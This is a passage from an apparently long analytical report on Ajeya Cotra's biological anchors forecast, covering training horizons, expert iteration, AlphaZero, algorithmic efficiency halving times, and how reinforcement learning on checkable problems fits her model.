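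Cotra imagines developers combining these methods. They might choose work with a horizon of hours or days, find that most of what the model learns at a five-minute horizon carries over, and use human feedback for much of the rest. People could make up for any remaining weaknesses. If the horizon would otherwise be several months, she finds it highly plausible that these methods together could shorten it by two or three orders of magnitude, to a medium horizon. Reaching a short horizon would take a reduction of five or six orders of magnitude, which is partly why she gives the medium-horizon anchor more weight than the short-horizon one.

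### Composing short reasoning steps

The shortcut that most resembles later reasoning models starts from how people explain their decisions. Someone who sells a company might say that the offer was good because the company isn't worth more. To be worth more, it would need many more users, and the owner has no good ideas for finding them. The decision may affect the next ten years, but each step in the explanation takes only a moment to think through.

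Cotra suggests training a model to carry out short steps like these. The developer then runs the model repeatedly, either to build a long chain of deductions or to carry out a tree search, which explores many possible continuations and follows the promising ones further. This is slow, but it can lead to a better decision than the model would make immediately. Finally, the developer trains the model to give the result of the slow process directly. This way, the model can learn to solve a problem over a short horizon even if the problem seemed to need a long one.

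She says this is essentially the idea behind several existing algorithms, including expert iteration and the one DeepMind used to train AlphaZero.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their method uses an "apprentice", a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead, and an "expert", a tree search that tries out continuations first. Training repeats four steps:

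1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how strongly it favours each move.
3. Training adjusts the apprentice to predict those preferences from the position alone.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger.

The researchers first checked whether a network could imitate a search that simulated 10,000 games before each move. After training on about 400,000 of the search's moves, the network won 87 of 162 games against it without using any lookahead itself.

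They then used the network to guide the search. The guided search won 97% of its games against the original, while doubling the number of simulations in the original search produced a win rate of only 56%. Later apprentices comfortably beat earlier experts, so the method had gone well beyond copying a fixed teacher. The final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 simulations per move.

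### AlphaZero

DeepMind independently developed the same approach for AlphaGo Zero, using about 100,000 times as much training computation as Anthony and colleagues. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then extended it from Go to chess and shogi. The resulting program, AlphaZero, starts with only random parameters and the rules of the game.

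Its network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the final result, v. During training, a search with 800 simulations uses both outputs to produce a better set of move probabilities, π. AlphaZero chooses its move from π and continues to the end of the game, where the rules determine the result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters, θ, to reduce

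(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is small when the network predicts the result well, and the second is small when its move probabilities match those from the search. The last term discourages large parameter values. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version did not lose any of its 100 games against Stockfish.

The network therefore gets feedback from the search on every move and also learns from the result of the whole game. It still needs this long-range feedback, because without game results it could not learn which positions are good, but the search makes much better use of it.

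The search itself takes a lot of computation. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and only 64, of a newer type, to train the networks. Each move in training takes roughly 800 runs of the network. At Cotra's 0.1 to 10 runs per subjective second, 800 runs would take between 80 subjective seconds and a little over two subjective hours. By that rough calculation, composing steps could shorten a year-long horizon to minutes or hours, but probably not to one second.

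### How reasoning models differ

Training a reasoning model resembles this in many ways. The model can already produce plausible short steps, and it uses many of them to reach an answer it could not have given immediately. Training then makes whatever worked more likely. This requires a way to tell what worked, such as the rules of chess or the known answer to a mathematics problem.

The main difference is that the model in Cotra's scheme learns to imitate only the final output of the slow process, so that it can later give a similar answer quickly. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually also reinforces the steps that led to a successful answer. The model therefore keeps writing out its reasoning, and the developer pays for that computation every time someone asks a question.

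Expert iteration also uses a separate search algorithm to compare alternative moves. A reasoning model usually searches within the text it writes, for example by abandoning one approach and trying another. In this respect its training is closer to REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm in which the network must both discover good plans and learn from them. Anthony and colleagues compared the two on Hex and found that expert iteration learned stronger play faster.

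The horizons also differ. AlphaZero gets a target for each move, whereas a reasoning model scored only on its final answer gets none until it has finished all its working. At three or four words per subjective second, 10,000 words of working take about three-quarters of an hour, which is a medium horizon by Cotra's definition.

This leaves open how to train a model when no one can reliably check the answer, as with the decision to sell a company. Cotra also mentions iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for such cases. As OpenAI describes it, people break a slightly harder task into pieces that the current model can handle, and the combined solution becomes training data for the next model. OpenAI contrasts this with expert iteration, which strengthens a training signal that already exists. Reasoning models that learn from checkable mathematics and code are closer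 to expert iteration, so they provide less evidence about whether combining solutions to smaller tasks would work for business decisions.

### Mixing short and long horizons

The shortcuts may work for some skills and fail for others, so the overall horizon, H, depends on how much of the training still needs slow feedback. Some researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for almost all the training computation. The model would then need very little extra training for longer tasks, and H would be short.

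On a less optimistic view, perhaps 1% or 10% of the examples have to involve long behaviour, especially learning complex new skills over months or years. If 1% of the examples last a year each, the average is more than three and a half days, even if the rest take no time.

Cotra's exponential-decay model lies between these views. In it, each level of skill takes the same share, q, of the examples left over from the shorter levels. Her results for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8 follow if there are ten levels, from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times as long as the one before, and the last level takes all the remaining examples. The same calculation gives the other two rows.

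| q | Effective horizon length |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 25 days |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes |
| 0.9 | 9 seconds |

When q is 0.8, only about one example in two million lasts 32 years, but those examples still contribute more than half of the 15-minute average. A shortcut that works for nearly all examples could therefore still leave most of the training compute necessary. Cotra initially favoured the view that long-horizon training would dominate, but ended up very uncertain. She thinks different intuitions about this are an important reason people disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.

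### Why fixed weights matter

Cotra thought the probability of short horizons should rise between 2020 and 2030 or 2040, as developers learned to use these shortcuts. But the published model keeps the weights fixed, so the short-horizon anchor gets 20% whether the forecast is for 2025 or 2045.

The model can therefore represent a shortcut that starts working later only through the gradual fall in the requirement as algorithms improve. The short-horizon median is lower than the medium-horizon one by a factor of 3,000, or between 11 and 12 halvings. If the requirement halves every two to three years, that drop takes 23 to 35 years. Developers might learn to replace day-long feedback with minute-long feedback much faster than that.

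It also makes later successes harder to interpret. Suppose a developer shows in 2026 that a model can learn to run long software projects from exercises that take a few minutes. If a good team could have worked out the method within a few years of 2020, the 2020 requirement was probably lower than Cotra's median, and the short-horizon anchor deserved more weight from the start. If the method depended on later discoveries, the requirement may have been as high in 2020 as she thought and has fallen since. A forecaster who both raises the short-horizon weight and counts the method as algorithmic progress counts the same improvement twice and will expect transformative AI too soon.

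## How later efficiency gains enter through a halving time

The 2020 requirement applies to one year's methods, but the forecast runs to 2100, so Cotra lowers the requirement for each later year. Her rule is roughly

requirement in year t = 2020 requirement ÷ 2^((t − 2020) / h),

where h is the halving time, the number of years in which better algorithms halve the training computation needed for a fixed capability. The reduction stops at an improvement ceiling, which is her limit on how much better algorithms can save in total.

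With a halving time of three years, a model that needed 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 would need half as much in 2023 and a tenth as much in about 2030. The whole probability distribution moves down in this way, and Cotra says it may extend below her 2020 minimum of 10²³ FLOP in later years.

### A rate and a ceiling for each anchor

Part 4 of the report has a separate halving time and ceiling for each anchor:

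| Anchor | Halving time | Most that algorithms can save | Median in 2020 (FLOP) | Median by 2100 (FLOP) | Time to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100× | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ | 23 years |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100× | 10³¹ | 3 × 10²⁹ | 20 years |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000× | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10³⁰ | 30 years |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000× | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³¹ | 20 years |
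| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000× | 10³⁸ | 10³⁴ | 27 years |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000× | 10⁴¹ | 10³⁶ | 33 years |

The last column is a simple calculation that assumes steady halving right up to the ceiling. If progress slows down on the way, reaching the ceiling takes longer. (The short-horizon median falls by a factor of only about 30, although Cotra puts the room for improvement at two orders of magnitude. Rounding probably explains the difference.)

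*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's reason for using separate figures, which is that someone who thinks training a transformative model already takes little compute should also think there is little room to reduce it further. The anchors' medians therefore move closer together, spanning thirteen orders of magnitude in 2020 and ten by 2100.

The ceilings also limit how far the model can reflect training shortcuts that start working late. The medium-horizon median would have to fall by a factor of 3,000 to reach the short-horizon median, but the model lets it fall by at most a factor of 1,000, including the effect of every other improvement. The medium-horizon median therefore never drops below about three times the 2020 short-horizon median, however long the forecast runs.

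### The evidence behind the rates

Cotra relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Hernandez and Brown retrained six open-source image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019. They trained each one until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012, and recorded how many FLOP that took. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Over the seven years, the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved roughly every 16 months.

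Cotra also had some evidence from outside machine learning. With hardware held fixed, the time that commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covered mostly other kinds of software, and Cotra didn't examine it in detail. Paul Christiano, who knew its results, thought they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

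Cotra's own halving times, 24 to 42 months, are 1.5 to 2.6 times longer than Hernandez and Brown's. In the passage of Part 4 that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes, she gives three reasons for assuming slower progress:

- Image classification and the optimisation problems are narrow tasks with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could work on directly.
- Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could only make one cheaper indirectly, by improving other models and hoping the improvements carried over.
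- A transformative model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control, before its cost halved.

These arguments were reasonable, but she had little evidence for the size of the adjustment. She writes that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", less than for any other main part of the model, and that some readers would want to adjust in the opposite direction. According to the retrospective, those readers would have been right. It says later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find.

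Each halving time is also a single number, so all the compute estimates within an anchor fall at one fixed rate. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objects that the final forecast therefore leaves out Cotra's uncertainty about algorithmic progress. Using a range of rates would have put more probability on both early and late dates.

For some purposes the halving time makes little difference. Forecasters in the XPT tournament predicted training efficiency on image classification up to 2030, and their predictions implied a halving time of 1.6 years. When the tournament's organisers lengthened this to 2.7 years, to mimic Cotra's adjustment, the output of her model hardly changed. The ceilings on efficiency gains may be part of the reason. A thousandfold efficiency gain takes 16 years at the shorter halving time and 27 at the longer, so either way it is complete well before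 2100.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers now usually describe such savings as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to grow to reach the same performance without the improvement. If a new method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to match what an old one achieves with 4 × 10²⁵, the gain is four. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function, f(C), such that training with the new method and C/f(C) FLOP gives the same performance as training with the old method and C FLOP.

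By using a halving time, Cotra in effect assumes that f doubles at regular intervals and, for any one anchor, is the same for every C. The halving time covers any improvement that reduces the training needed to reach a fixed capability, from a small change to the optimiser to an entirely new architecture.

If the old method's performance levels off below what a transformative model needs, no value of C is large enough, and the gain isn't a finite number. In practice the measure also fails when the gain is finite but very large, because nobody can check a claim that the old method would have worked with a trillion times more computation.

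*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, lists several developments that it describes as important but not really captured by efficiency. They include training on human ratings, long reasoning before an answer, handling images as well as text, and using tools. Another is handling long inputs. The original Transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, could in principle read a text of any length, but beyond a fairly low limit it needed so much memory that the chips did almost no useful work. Removing that limit let models do new things, and it is hard to estimate how many FLOP that was worth.

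*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) addresses the problem with two quantities. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computation produces on those tasks. The usual models of AI research combine the two. Tadepalli points out that they therefore imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

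Cotra needs this distinction less because she fixes the capability in advance and asks only how much compute it would take to reach it. She asks whether 2020 methods could reach that capability with any amount of compute.

### Breakthroughs and the remaining 10%

Cotra separates incremental progress, which the halving times describe, from "breakthrough" progress. A breakthrough would bring the difficulty of training a transformative model down from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible".

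It would most naturally belong in the 10% of cases in which even the evolution anchor is too low, but her calculation assumes that those cases don't produce transformative AI this century. She calls this assumption "somewhat conservative". Her graph of the combined distribution shows a curve for these cases, but the curve is a placeholder and doesn't affect the dates.

The assumption has little effect on the forecast. If there were an even chance that a breakthrough would make transformative AI possible by 2100 in these cases, the overall probability of transformative AI by then would rise from about 78% to 83%. The size of the remainder matters more. If it were 25%, the highest figure Cotra calls defensible, and the anchors' weights shrank in proportion, the probability by 2100 would fall to 65%, and by 2050 from 47% to 39%.

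Some large discoveries fit neither category. Suppose 2020 methods would have worked with 10³⁸ FLOP, and someone then finds a way to do it with 10³⁰. The model was already feasible in principle, so this isn't one of the 10% of cases. But the reduction is a factor of 100 million, which exceeds the long-horizon ceiling of 10,000.

### Rates measured since 2020

The best-known later estimate comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. Cotra's halving times are three to five times as long.

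Most estimates since then are higher still. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range from 3× to 60× a year. The highest figure is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, MIRI identified the models that reached it with less training computation than any before them, and fitted a line through those models. A weighted average of the slopes gives 60× a year, and the median slope gives 16×. For the following year, MIRI expected about 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

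Lines like these often depend on a few models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, with roughly a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

Statistical models use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common capability scale, had too few suitable models to test whether the saving depends on how much computation a developer uses.

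| Source | What the figure covers | Saving per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | A transformative model | 1.2× to 1.4× | 2 to 3.5 years |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction of language-model training, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 11 months |
| Tadepalli | Four estimates pooled, mainly the cost of running models | 2.5× | 9 months |
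| Ho and colleagues | Language-model training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 8 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | A common capability scale | 6× | 5 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including later stages | 10× | 4 months |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2 to 3 months |

Every measured rate in the table is faster than Cotra's assumption, but the rows don't all measure what she needed. She wanted to know how the computation required to train the first transformative model would fall. MIRI measures how quickly later developers can match a capability that someone has already reached. Those developers have a big advantage because they can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the BERT language model with about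 3% of the training computation. The 3% doesn't include the computation used to train BERT, which had to exist before DistilBERT could be distilled from it.

### Expected and observed growth

The retrospective uses John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 with the expectations of Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023. Cotra and Davidson had expected "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold each year.

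The forecasters expected total growth of 3.6-fold a year, which happens to match the growth Epoch AI observed in computation alone. The rest of the observed growth came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year when the forecasters had expected about 1.3-fold. That difference accounts for roughly three-quarters of the forecast's shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Over five years, the expected growth compounds to a factor of about 600, and the observed growth to about 140,000.

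When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030. The retrospective concludes that a correct figure for algorithmic progress would by itself have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. The arithmetic seems right, but the threefold figure is one of the disputed estimates.

### Savings that grow with scale

Using a single halving time means assuming that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on small language models, comparing Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that Transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

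Most of the other changes they tested were small. New activation functions, normalisation methods and optimisers each saved less than a factor of two. The individual gains, including the one from switching to Transformers, multiply to 21.7×, but the combined changes produced only 7.9×.

The researchers then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023. They could account for a 3,360-fold improvement since 2012, which breaks down as follows:

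- 352× from replacing LSTMs with Transformers
- 3.7× from a better balance between model size and data, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and which is known as Chinchilla scaling
- 2.6× from everything else

The first two gains grow with scale, so developers who used more computation every year got more out of them every year, even when nobody had invented anything new. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly due to this effect. In its example, the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. An analysis like Ho and colleagues' would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though the algorithms had not changed.

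The estimated rate of efficiency gains therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more computation than the last. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because their advantage over the Transformer is a constant factor of two.

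The right baseline for Cotra is the methods of 2020, which already included Transformers, so the 352× gain is part of her starting point. The remaining gain is 3.7 × 2.6, or about tenfold, and some of that also predates her report. These changes could therefore have lowered the 2020 requirement by at most a factor of ten by 2023. Cotra's halving times allow for a factor of two to three over the same period, so she may still have been too pessimistic, but by much less than a comparison with the eight-month figure suggests.

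The reconstruction leaves out most improvements in data and everything that happens after the first stage of training. As Epoch AI points out, it also extrapolates from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope of a curve makes a big difference. Reaching a transformative model would require extrapolating much further. If the gain from some change doubles whenever training computation grows tenfold, it will be 512 times larger at 10³¹ FLOP than at 10²². Nobody could set a sensible ceiling on such a gain from experiments at the scale of 2020.

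Chinchilla scaling, which saves computation by training a smaller model on more data, is also hard to represent in Cotra's formula. Her formula bases the model's size on the brain. With that size fixed, the new rule would increase the amount of data, and training would require more computation. The saving can therefore enter only through the halving time.

### Better data

Epoch AI doubts that new algorithms could explain its best guess of 10× efficiency gains a year. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Epoch AI thinks much of the improvement came from data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they select and rewrite text carefully, generate some of it with other models, and pay experts to write more.

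*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* works through a small example. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computation to train GPT-2 in 2019. By early 2026, a program called nanochat could train a model of similar ability for $73, about 600 times less. The post suggests this breakdown:

- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 5× from better learning algorithms
- 2.5× from making better use of the hardware
- 8× from better data

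These are guesses chosen to multiply to the right total, but they show how much the halving time depends on which improvements one counts. Excluding hardware, the cost halved about every 13 months. Counting only learning algorithms gives a halving time of three years, the same as Cotra's figure for short horizons. The post's broader estimate is similar, putting improvements in learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. The post relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence.

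Another difficulty is that Cotra defines her requirement on the assumption that developers already have the data they need, which could mean either data as good as anyone could prepare or only enough data of the usual kind. On the first reading, the 2020 figure already includes most of the saving from better data, so a forecaster who also includes that saving in the halving time counts it twice. On the second, the saving belongs in the halving time.

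### The largest training run in 2020 terms

If Cotra's halving time is replaced with a faster one, the ceilings soon matter more than the rate. The short-horizon anchor's ceiling is a hundredfold saving, which takes between six and seven halvings. At three years per halving, the anchor reaches that ceiling after about 20 years, around 2040. At eight months per halving, it would have taken 4.4 years and reached the ceiling at the end of 2024. Anyone who updates the rate therefore also has to decide whether they still accept the ceiling.

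The same arithmetic can convert a recent training run into 2020 terms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs up to 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Multiplying that by the gain in efficiency between July 2020 and the end of 2025 gives the amount of computation that 2020 methods would have needed for the same result:

| Assumed rate | Gain over 5.5 years | 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms |
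|---|---|---|
| Halving every 3 years | 3.6× | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Halving every 2 years | 6.7× | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| Halving every 8 months | 300× | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| 10× a year | 300,000× | 3 × 10³¹ |

At Cotra's rates, the run is still well below the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP. With an eight-month halving time, it is three times that median but about 1/300 of the short-horizon median. At 10× a year, it exceeds the short-horizon median and is a thousandth of the medium-horizon median.

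The last two rows ignore the ceilings. The ceiling is 100× for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, so the run counts as at most 10²⁸ FLOP against either of them, however fast algorithms improve.

Cotra's distribution puts a few percent of its probability below 10²⁸ FLOP and roughly 15% below 10³¹. The 15% consists of nearly all of the lifetime anchor's probability and half of the short-horizon anchor's. The choice of rate alone therefore determines whether a transformative training run in 2025 is a remote or a serious possibility in her model. According to the safety report, training computation is growing about fivefold a year. Combined with an eight-month halving time, this growth would raise the third row to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2026.

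## Whether reinforcement learning on checkable problems fits the definition

The biggest change in how developers train language models since Cotra's report has been reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics questions and programming tasks. This training turned chatbots into reasoning models. Anyone updating Cotra's forecast has to decide whether to treat it as evidence that 2020 methods were better than she thought, as an improvement on those methods, or as something her model can't represent.

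### How the training works

Developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. That stage is called pre-training, and everything after it is post-training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three kinds of post-training: imitating example answers, learning from human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Reasoning models depend mainly on the last of these, which repeats four steps:

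1. The developer gives the model a problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests.
2. The model makes several separate attempts, writing out its working each time.
3. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failures less likely.

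Nobody has to write the working or judge it. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses, the size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so training moves the model strongly towards the few correct attempts. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

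The base model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before this training can help. If it succeeds one time in ten, about 81% of groups of 16 attempts contain a correct answer. If it succeeds one time in 10,000, only about one group in 625 does, and almost all the computation is wasted.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, o1's likely predecessor was GPT-4o, and OpenAI trained o1 using both examples of reasoning and reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's charts, which Lambert reproduces, o1's accuracy on a school mathematics competition rises with both the amount of training and the time it spends on each question.

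Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an improvement from about 130 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to about 142 for o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and let anyone download its weights. R1 scores 139 on the same index, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, scores 136.5. The gap probably understates the effect of R1's training. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, so V3 already had some of the benefit. R1's training also included imitation of example answers, so it is harder to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

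### How much computation it takes

Epoch AI thinks that for the early models, this stage most likely added less than 20% to the training computation of the base model. The share has grown since then, but few figures are public. Lambert (2026) says in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* that post-training went from a fairly lightweight process to the main source of progress in leading models in 18 months.

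The most extreme example is Composer 1.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a business blog post, Cursor disclosed that it used more computation for reinforcement learning than went into pre-training the base model. Composer is a specialised product, so reinforcement learning may well account for a smaller share of computation in general models.

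A controlled experiment suggests why reinforcement learning's share should rise. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers stopped pre-training small models at different points and used the rest of a fixed budget for reinforcement learning. When the budget was small, almost all of it was best used for pre-training, because extra reinforcement learning couldn't make up for a weak starting model. As the budget grew, further pre-training helped less. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%. GPT-3 has nearly 9,000 times as many parameters, so the percentages may not apply to large models, but the increase fits what developers have done.

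Even if reinforcement learning takes a large share of a model's training computation, that amount is small compared with Cotra's anchors. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic disclosed training most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's short-horizon median is 100,000 times that limit.

### Where to enter the gain

Suppose this method makes some ability ten times cheaper to train. A forecaster could put the gain in one of three places:

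| Place | What the forecaster has to believe | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The 2020 requirement | A good team could have worked out the method within a few years of 2020 | Short horizons get more weight |
| The halving time | The method depended on later discoveries | The requirement falls faster after 2020 |
| Outside the model | The gain is too uneven to be one number, or more training with older methods would never match it | The forecaster has to add a separate assumption |

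Using two of these for the same gain counts it twice. Suppose the 2020 requirement was 10³¹ FLOP. A forecaster might lower it to 10³⁰ because the method was already within reach. If they then also count the same tenfold saving as algorithmic progress since 2020, the requirement falls to 10²⁹, a hundredfold reduction based on evidence for a tenfold one.

On Cotra's assumptions, that mistake brings the forecast forward by 2.7 years. Cheaper computation, bigger budgets and better algorithms (at her short-horizon rate) together double the ratio of affordable to required computation about every ten months, so the ratio takes that long to grow tenfold.

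The gain from reinforcement learning on checkable problems is easy to count twice because published rates of algorithmic progress cover different things. The eight-month halving time comes from models that predate this kind of training, so someone who lowers the 2020 requirement because of reasoning models can still use that rate. The higher estimates from Epoch AI and MIRI already include at least some of the gain.

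### What a team could have done from 2020

One argument for including the method in the 2020 requirement is that little of it was new. Reinforcement learning on sampled attempts is decades old, and Cotra's report discusses both unit-test rewards and expert iteration. Cotra also imagines a model that spends a few subjective years, perhaps a few hours of clock time, trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, and then gets feedback on the result from a human overseer. With an automatic checker instead of the overseer and a shorter attempt, this would be very like the training of a reasoning model. But she presents it as a long-horizon run, which would be extremely expensive.

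The dates also fit, though only just. Two to five years from July 2020 is July 2022 to July 2025. OpenAI released the o1 preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

The main objection is that these dates show what the whole field achieved, using base models improved by four years of work on data, architecture and training. In 2020, the same reinforcement learning would have started from something like GPT-3, which would have failed almost every hard problem and so learned very little.

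But Cotra's hypothetical team would have had far more computation and could have used it to make up for inefficient methods. With an eight-month halving time, the computation needed for a given level of performance would have fallen about 76-fold between July 2020 and September 2024. Even if GPT-4o took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, an equally good base model would have needed about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 methods, less than a thousandth of the short-horizon median.

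More computation can't replace everything that developers learned in those years. GPT-3 could handle only about 1,500 words at a time, much less than a reasoning model may write while solving one hard problem. The team would have had to overcome that limit, build a large set of checkable problems and discover that the training worked, within the few years it had. Cotra doesn't say how many researchers the team would have. With the resources of a large laboratory, it seems more likely than not that the team would have succeeded, so the method probably belongs inside the 2020 requirement.

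A successful training shortcut is a reason to give the short-horizon anchor more weight. It doesn't justify dividing that anchor's median by ten, because the anchor already allows for such shortcuts. Suppose, for illustration, that success on mathematics and code was twice as likely if the anchor is right as if it is wrong. Its weight should then rise from 20% to 33%. Cotra's strongest reason for expecting long horizons was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills over months, and success in competition mathematics is weak evidence about that kind of learning.

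### Long attempts and a short average horizon

Counting this as short-horizon training may seem odd, since the model often has to work for a long time before it gets any feedback. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers tasks that take people about 90 minutes. OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, could complete half of them. The paper estimates that one attempt might take more than a million tokens of output. If the only feedback is success or failure, the model gets less than one bit of information from all that text.

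A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or between two and three subjective days, well into Cotra's medium range.

But H is an average over all training examples. In pre-training, every token is an example and lasts about a fifth of a subjective second. There are trillions of tokens, so a few million long problems hardly change the number of examples, although they add subjective time. If reinforcement learning accounts for half of the processing, the average doubles to a little under half a second. Reinforcement learning would have to account for more than 99% of the processing before the average reached 32 seconds, the median of the short-horizon range.

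By this measure, current reasoning models are short-horizon models, even if some of their training tasks last for days. However, this calculation covers only models trained so far. A transformative model might need so much slow feedback that reinforcement learning would take a thousand times as much computation as pre-training, which would make H about a thousand times larger.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the gain

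A forecaster who thinks the method depended on later discoveries needs a number to factor into the halving time. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training computation GPT-4o would have needed to match the reasoning models that OpenAI probably built on it.

They first collected the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on a benchmark, along with the computation used to train each model, and fitted an S-shaped curve relating the two. Then they took a reasoning model's score, found the amount of pre-training computation at which the curve reached that score, and divided it by the amount used for GPT-4o. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

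o1 at its high setting had a gain of about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level. The analysis also covered the hardest level of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Across the three benchmarks, early reasoning models typically had gains of around 10×.

Ho and Berg found similar gains for Anthropic's models when they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ran from 1× to 100×, again with a central value of about 10×. Because users can turn Claude 3.7's extended thinking on or off, they could also separate the effect of the training from that of thinking for longer. The two effects were about equal, at roughly 3.2× each, and multiply to give the total gain of about 10×.

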